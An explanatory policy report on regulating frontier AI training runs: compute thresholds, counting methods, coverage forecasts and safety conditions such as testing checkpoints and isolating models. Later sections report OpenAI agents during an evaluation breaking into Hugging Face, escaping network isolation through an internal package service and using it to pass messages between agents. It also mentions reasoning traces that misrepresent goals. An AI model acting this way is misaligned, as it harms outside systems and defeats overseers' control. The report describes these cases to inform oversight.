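# Safety, Ethical and Environmental Rules for AI Training Runs

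## What is a training run, and why regulate it?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or substantially changes one, by using data to adjust the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest runs produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and one such run can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

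Since 2023, researchers and governments have discussed allowing such runs only under rules. Safety rules might include tests a model must pass before its training continues. Ethical rules would cover matters such as the origin of the data and the treatment of the people who label it. Environmental rules would cover the electricity and water a run uses and the carbon its power supply emits. Most proposals use the amount of computation to determine which runs the rules cover, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, as Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

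### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages that overlap in practice. In the first, developers and data workers gather text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful or private material.

Pretraining comes next. A language model usually learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Software compares each prediction with the actual text, calculates how the parameters contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the result is a base model, which contains a broad range of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

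Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or a mechanical check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

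Developers then build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and often "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and use tools such as a web browser. They may release the product to customers, and they can also use the model internally, where outsiders see very little of it. Updates after release often involve more fine-tuning, so training has no single end date.

Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and advised regulators to count only pretraining. But by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and models needed more training resources to learn to reason step by step. A rule that covers only pretraining would therefore miss much of what now makes a model capable.

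### Counting a run

AI chips perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The data centre supplies them with electricity, cooling and a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one model at once. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

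No real run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they already track chip-hours, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

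An illustrative run shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at a utilisation of 40%:

- Combined working speed: 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Duration: 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days
- Chip time: 50,000 chips × 1,389 hours = about 69 million chip-hours

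If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the training compute would stay the same, but the duration and chip-hours would double. A wasteful developer's run would therefore count as larger under a rule based on chip-hours, but not under one based on FLOP.

Two more terms matter for energy. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the computing equipment's own consumption. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It happens when a customer asks a chatbot a question, and also during reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers that are then scored.

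### The model, the run and the facility

The idea of regulating AI through computing power took shape in several research proposals in 2023, which Sastry and colleagues brought together in 2024. Shavit suggested that chips could keep secure logs of their activity. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks do with account holders. Anderljung and colleagues argued for safety rules on the development of frontier models as well as their use.

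President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 turned part of this into a reporting duty. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), is still a handy illustration, since it attached separate duties to three things:

- **The run.** Companies had to inform the government of ongoing or planned training of powerful models, and of the physical and digital security around the training process. This duty could arise before any model existed.
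- **The model.** Companies had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. There has to be a model to test.
- **The facility.** Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. An owner who rented out every chip and trained nothing would have owed this report all the same.

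A project can trigger one of these duties without the other. A run slightly larger than the illustrative one would have crossed the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, so the developer would have had to report the model. But its 50,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the order's threshold for clusters, so nobody would have had to report the cluster.

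President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary federal oversight of advanced models. It did not require licensing or advance clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU's AI Act focuses on models, but some of its duties apply during training. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the interpretation in the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties for general-purpose models apply from the start of pretraining. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it states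 that existing regimes impose obligations at the moment a run is complete. Both the American order and the European rules call for information and risk management during a run, but neither requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before starting one.

### The case for acting on the run

Much of the argument for regulating training is about timing. Once a model is trained, its parameters are a file that thieves can steal or its owner can publish, and after that nobody can recall it. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the computing power that training took. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on use alone would not protect against the most severe risks, because no regulator could reliably find every computer running a dangerous model.

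They also warned that a model might do damage before release, inside the company that made it. In 2024 this worry was largely theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the break-in in a brief investigation the next month. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

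The episode is good evidence for rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for rules on the training run itself, since the break-in happened during an evaluation. But training and evaluation have become more alike. In pretraining a model only predicts data, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write and execute code or operate tools, so it can affect other computers while it is still learning. OpenAI now requires the same monitoring for training and evaluation when its stronger models have tools.

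Training runs are also practical to regulate because they depend on chips and electricity. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can count. Developers can't use the same chip at the same time, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A large run also needs so much electricity that it is hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from bigger pretraining runs, regulators could track these scarce inputs to learn which companies were scaling up and to forecast roughly how capable the next model would be.

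Frontier training also involves few organisations; Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of them. Toner and Fist summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023. They noted that the most compute-intensive models of the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at those models would automatically exempt small developers.

The reasoning for environmental rules is simpler because the run itself causes the harm. Power stations burn fuel to supply it whether or not anyone ever uses the model.

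### The case against

Most harm from AI arises when people use it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad ends. A model that writes a bank's letters to its customers can write a fraudster's letters just as well, and nothing in its training separates the two. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, partly agrees but argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Toner and Fist, who favour some regulation of frontier models, accept that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not stem mainly from the most advanced systems. Rules on the largest training runs would therefore do little about those problems.

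This objection also applies to the environmental argument. Sastry and colleagues note that inference across all users generally costs many times more than training. If electricity use is split in roughly the same way, limiting training alone would address the smaller share of it.

A training run also reveals little about what the model will do. The owner of a data centre can observe chips, power and network traffic, but none of these shows whether a model will help someone write malware. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They would use it to decide which models to examine more closely, and would generally base the choice of safeguards on tests of the model itself.

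Those tests also have limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and it suspended access to the model. OpenAI had full access and still learned of the failures only through use, so an inspector reading the training records would probably not have found them sooner. Monitoring a model's written reasoning during training helps, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals.

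Some capability also appears after training. Ansari argues that a skill which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that compensates during use by reasoning for longer or sampling many answers. These figures are illustrative, but the direction matches what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. It also warns that criteria such as training compute may quickly go out of date and could prove difficult to update. Rules could instead apply at the inference stage, but Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for doing this and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

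These objections are strongest against rules that use the size of a run to estimate how dangerous the model is. They are much weaker against rules about how the developer conducts the run, such as whether the parameters are safe from theft, whether a model with tools can reach the internet, and how much energy the site uses, because someone can check these facts during the run.

### What an enforceable rule has to name

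A regulator cannot enforce an instruction to train responsibly, so a rule on safety, ethics or energy has to settle six points. The right-hand column shows how far the 2023 order settled them when it required developers to report planned training.

| Point | What the rule has to state | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Developer, compute provider or facility owner, and from what size | Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, models above a compute threshold |
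| What to measure | A quantity or fact that two inspectors would record alike | Total operations in training |
| Limit or duty | What the company must do, or must not exceed | Report the training and the security around it |
| Evidence | The records or tests that show compliance | The company's own information, reports or records |
| Who checks | A body with access and competence | The Secretary of Commerce was to require the reports; the section set up no inspections |
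| What follows a breach | A penalty, a correction or a halt | The section named no penalty |

The order was fairly precise on the first three points and gave little detail on the rest, which suited a measure meant to give the government information. A condition that could stop a run would have to spell out all six. Toner and Fist found in 2023 that licences to train were not ready for legislation, because developers had no settled practices for managing the risks, agencies lacked expertise, and a heavy burden might push companies to build systems outside the rules. They thought reporting could start at once.

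Different kinds of rule tend to fail at different points. A meter can measure electricity use, but a rule capping it must still say whether failed attempts and shared cooling count towards the total. A duty to protect a model's parameters from theft is easy to state, but compliance is hard to prove because a successful thief may leave no trace. An inspector cannot measure compliance with a requirement to treat data workers fairly until someone specifies the pay, the hours and which subcontractors it covers.

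## Which training runs would the rules cover?

Most laws that single out the largest training runs use one of two compute thresholds. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use ten times as much, 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 order. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. China has no such law, but Heim and Koessler noted that an early draft of one listed training compute among the signs of "critical AI".

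| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, in the Commission's guidance | The model generates language, or turns text into images or video | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models | Duties apply since August 2025 |
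| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Rescinded January 2025 |

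The illustrative run uses 10^26 FLOP, well above the European threshold. California and New York cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the run would fall just outside both laws.

### How the European threshold works

The AI Act sets no compute threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative one of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically need about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess, transcribe speech or forecast the weather still falls outside the rules because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and training it with more compute would not change that.

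The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, which brings the Act's heavier duties. Under *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The guidelines make this difficult because the developer has to supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and gives wide reach and scaffolding as examples of what could make a smaller model risky.

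France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold to spare local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio have supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission could make the change itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. By February 2026 a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 with that year's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

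### Two ways to count compute

The guidelines let developers choose their method and describe two. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

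The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. If a model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, entering the total in the formula would overstate its compute roughly tenfold.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the utilisation. For the illustrative run, 50,000 × 5,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 gives 10^26 FLOP. The run would take 58 days and use about 69 million chip-hours. It would pass the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold in under an hour and a half and its 10^25 FLOP threshold on the sixth day.

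Someone who knows a run's chip-hours but not its utilisation can calculate only the maximum compute it could have used. Sixty-nine million chip-hours at full speed would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. This matters for anyone checking a developer's declared total, because a compute provider often knows the chip-hours but not the utilisation.

Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the count. Chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed could report about half the real total.

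Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its assumptions. An honest estimate of 10^26 could therefore mean anything from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. This whole range is far above the European threshold, so the error makes no difference there. If California accepted the same margin, whether its law applied to such a run would depend on the error in the estimate.

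Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run starts, because they allocate chips before training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, and the notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they arrived at it. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep tracking their compute use, because later training could still take the model over the threshold.

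### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which computations count as training. A developer may run a small experiment hundreds of times, use one model to write training data for another, and abandon a large run halfway through. For the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, they count only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

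| Activity | Counted towards the EU's 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Updating the model through reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training a separate reward model to score its answers | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
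| Earlier training of parameters reused in the new model | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | No |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | No |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards some of the data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed the full set to find those ten. The guidelines do not specify how to count the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Those answers are privately generated data that shape the parameters, so they probably count under the general rule. Including them could raise the total substantially, since writing long answers can take up much of the compute in reinforcement learning.

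An abandoned run counts toward the total if the developer carries its parameters into the next attempt, but it need not count if engineers only learn from it and start again from scratch. Anyone checking the total would need to know where the final model's starting parameters came from.

These choices can matter a lot. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^24 FLOP and starts again. It then uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 10^24 for generating private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning.

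- Pretraining alone: 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold
- With synthetic data and reinforcement learning, as the guidelines require: 1.2 × 10^25, above it
- With the abandoned run as well: 1.6 × 10^25

Heim and Koessler prefer the first of these totals. They argue that research on scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with compute, measured pretraining compute, and that recalculating the total after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical. Their position was more convincing when post-training used little compute. In this example, the rules would not cover the model under their approach, because the developer had moved a quarter of the effective work out of pretraining.

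Distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent toward the student's total, though they do count the compute used to generate private data for the student. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and 5 × 10^24 to train a student, and only the parent would cross the EU's threshold. The developer could then release just the student, which would have some of the parent's skill. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own training cost more than $5 million.

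### Who is responsible for a modified model?

When the original developer keeps training a model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so later compute adds to the earlier total. A developer can't restart the count by giving an update a new name. California similarly adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run.

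The European Commission treats a company that changes another company's model as the developer of a new model if the changes take more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model from the illustrative run, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company modifying the model may not know how much compute the original training run used, since developers often keep that secret. If the company can't estimate the amount either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this case, that makes the test ten times stricter than it would be for a company that knew the original figure. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify the model would take on a developer's systemic-risk duties if it couldn't estimate the size of the original run, but not if it knew the size.

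The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that, among the general-purpose models they knew of, fine-tuning had used at most about 14% as much compute as pretraining. The test protects small firms that adapt a model to their own documents. But it measures how much compute a change takes, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of fine-tuning, especially if its parameters are public, and the test would not make that person responsible for a new model.

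### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, so a model that only its maker uses might seem exempt. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

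The exemption covers only some internal uses. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a developer building its own model into an AI system can claim an exception for purely internal use only if the model poses no systemic risk. Most models above 10^25 FLOP could not meet that condition.

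The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made this a practical question. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She concludes that companies cannot assume the Act exempts a model just because it stays in-house. She also raises the case of AI systems that help build their successors, often entirely inside a company.

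Whether this covers an internal model probably depends on what the model does. If staff use an unreleased model every day to write the code behind a chatbot sold in Europe, the company would struggle to argue that the model isn't essential to the product. A model that researchers train, test and delete fits the research exclusion much better. Many internal models fall between these two cases, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

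The timing is also awkward. The guidelines ask developers to estimate compute before training, but the duties apply to a company that intends to put the model on the market. A company that had not decided whether to release a model could argue that it had nothing to notify. It would then be clear only after the run whether the rules covered it, too late for them to serve part of their purpose.

California avoids much of this problem by covering anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its threshold. It also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. For regulating training, this is the better starting point because coverage does not depend on a later business decision.

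### How many models would be covered?

Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute behind leading models because developers seldom publish it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a figure of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. The research group Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times the illustrative run and 50 times the EU threshold.

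Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would cross each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with Epoch AI's database of notable models and estimated how fast the world's total AI compute would grow. They had two estimates of annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical trend. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a central estimate of about 4.1-fold.

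They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide that training compute among models, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of the compute. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest accounted for about 90% of the total. They also varied the largest run's share from 5% to 50% and simulated the results many times.

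| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the number of models grew steadily from 30 to the median forecast, it would reach about 65 by December 2026. This interpolation is rough because Kumar and Manning expected each year to add more models than the last, but it fits Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold in the coming months. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better check than outside estimates.

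The number of models subject to the law could be lower than forecast, because some large models are available only in China and some image or video models may not count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because the database misses less prominent models and the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing ones. The forecast's assumption about how compute is split between training and other uses may also be wrong. If developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, more models might cross the threshold even if pretraining runs don't grow.

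The number of covered models can grow faster than the number of companies, because one developer may release several. Each model still brings the regulator another notification, another set of tests and possibly a dispute over its classification. A threshold that covered a small group of models in 2025 could leave the AI Office with well over a hundred to monitor by 2028.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

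Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before it knows what they can do. More training compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the autumn of 2024, defended compute thresholds by arguing that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would cost small companies a great deal, and that most of the models tested would be ones nobody had reason to fear.

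The main objection is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training improvements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26, California's threshold. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were undermining the EU's method before its rules took effect.

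Counting more kinds of compute can solve part of the problem. The EU total already includes reinforcement learning, and Transformer suggested that a threshold could include inference compute too. But inference has no natural end, so a developer could not give a final figure for it before training. The same model might answer one question in a second and work on another for a week, and customers can decide how much compute to give it. Under the EU guidelines, inference counts only where it helps to create the model, for example by generating private training data.

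Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objects instead that a rule based on FLOP is not neutral between technical methods, as EU technology law usually tries to be. A company that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute may escape duties that a less efficient competitor has to meet.

There is still a case for a compute threshold as a first filter, but these criticisms affect how high it should be. If it is too low, some developers will send notifications about harmless models, and if it is too high, the regulator may not know that a dangerous one exists. Where crossing the threshold brings only a notification and some tests, setting it too low does much less harm than setting it too high, so a low figure makes sense. If crossing it could stop a run or bring heavy costs, a low threshold does more harm, and compute alone is too weak a reason to impose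 those consequences.

Future updates could raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They also list two reasons to raise it: cheaper chips bring more small companies over the threshold, and experience may show that models of a certain size are fairly safe. France and Germany argued for raising it because of the burden on companies, which does not show that models trained with 10^25 FLOP have become safer.

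### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

A threshold could rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning made forecasts for a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule would cover the illustrative run.

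A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, but a moving threshold could exempt a run even though its model is as dangerous as before. If one company completed a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the rules would no longer cover the illustrative run. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor might keep secret. A fixed figure that is reviewed regularly is easier to follow. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, though they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

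Rules could also use a spending threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that met thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the illustrative run would cost about $139 million and meet both conditions. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $69 million and be exempt. A spending threshold protects small firms well, but it requires a standard price for chips that a developer owns, and it exempts more models as computing gets cheaper.

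Developer size is more useful for deciding who can bear a heavy duty than for judging risk. SB 53 places its more demanding requirements on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would go further by covering a large developer's internal research even when no single run stood out. But revenue is a poor guide to risk, because a new company with billions from investors could train a frontier model before selling anything.

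Measured capability comes closest to what regulators care about. Tests can show whether a model finds serious software flaws or helps a novice with dangerous biology, however much compute it was trained with. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators can't use measured capability to decide which runs developers must report in advance. Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. It would track ability more closely than raw compute, but developers would first have to agree on how much to adjust for each improvement.

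Some versions of SB 1047 tried to address this by also covering models whose abilities matched those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer called the clause "a bit of a fudge" but thought it worth having. Such a clause could be useful alongside a low compute threshold. Developers would use the threshold to determine before training whether to notify the regulator, and the rules could also cover a smaller model if tests during or after the run showed that it was unexpectedly capable.

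## What safety conditions could apply during training?

A compute threshold determines which training runs the rules cover, but not what developers must do. Most of the conditions that governments, researchers and companies have proposed apply before training starts, during training, when staff first use the model, or at release. Earlier conditions can prevent more harm, but the people applying them know less about the model.

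### Before the run: notice, a plan and perhaps approval

The least burdensome condition is notice. The developer tells a regulator when a run will start, how much compute it expects to use, where the chips are, and whether the model will have tools such as a web browser. The rule must also set a deadline and specify which later changes require a new notice. The EU's two-week notification is mainly about the amount of compute, but adding reinforcement learning with tools may matter more for safety than a small increase in compute.

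A risk plan has to name the harms the developer is looking for, the tests the developer will use, the results that would stop the run and the person who would stop it. Writing the plan early saves money, because changing the data is still cheap. If the developer in the illustrative run realised on day 50 that it should have filtered out certain virology papers, it would already have spent about $120 million on chip time, at $2 per chip-hour.

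The most demanding kind of plan is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is low enough to accept. As well as listing what the developer will do, a safety case has to argue from evidence that these measures are enough. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet. Narrower claims about each barrier would support it, each with test results, so that a reviewer could challenge the weakest claim.

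*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as a goal. It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because a model's behaviour becomes more complex with each new level of capability.

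Approval means that the developer cannot start until a regulator agrees. Neither the EU nor California requires it. A law that did would need to state the grounds for refusal, a time limit, and what happens if the regulator misses it. A 30-day delay that left 50,000 chips idle would waste 36 million chip-hours, or $72 million at the same price, though the real cost would be lower because the developer would probably find other work for the chips. The default would still matter a great deal, because an agency too understaffed to meet the time limit would end up approving or blocking every run, depending on whether silence counts as approval or refusal.

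### Testing a half-trained model

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. To test a model during pretraining, evaluators take a checkpoint and usually fine-tune it a little so that it follows instructions. Otherwise it may fail a test on building malware only because it doesn't respond to the question. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two relevant features of company policies: a timetable for tests, which can include tests during training, and an intention not to underestimate what the model can do.

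A rule has to say when the tests take place. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for one at least every time effective compute doubled. If the tests in the illustrative run started at 10^25 FLOP, and each doubling of raw compute brought another, the schedule would be:

| Training compute so far | Day of the run |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 23 |
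| 8 × 10^25 | 46 |
| 10^26, end of run | 58 |

This schedule suits pretraining, where a model tends to improve by similar steps each time compute doubles, but it leaves 23 days without a test late in the run, when the model is most capable. It works less well for reinforcement learning, which can improve a particular skill quickly with little compute. A better rule might require a test before the model first gets tools and more tests at fixed intervals after that.

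The rule must also specify whether training continues during evaluations. If the run continues during a three-day round of tests, it adds about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the total, before anyone sees the results. If it pauses, 3.6 million chip-hours go unused, costing about $7 million per round. Continuing seems reasonable in pretraining, when the model has no tools, but pausing makes more sense just before reinforcement learning with tools.

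### Protecting the parameters and closing off the internet

A rule that requires developers to protect a model's parameters must specify which attackers they should defend against. Defences against outside criminals may not stop an employee with a password, and a foreign intelligence service could attack from outside or through an employee. An inspector can check who has access to the parameters and how fast data can leave the facility. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives security staff more time to detect a theft before it is complete.

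Similar barriers can keep a model with tools from reaching other computers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They also wrote files to the service, which let supposedly separate agents leave messages for one another. A rule against direct internet connections would not have prevented this, so isolation has to cover every service that an isolated machine shares with others.

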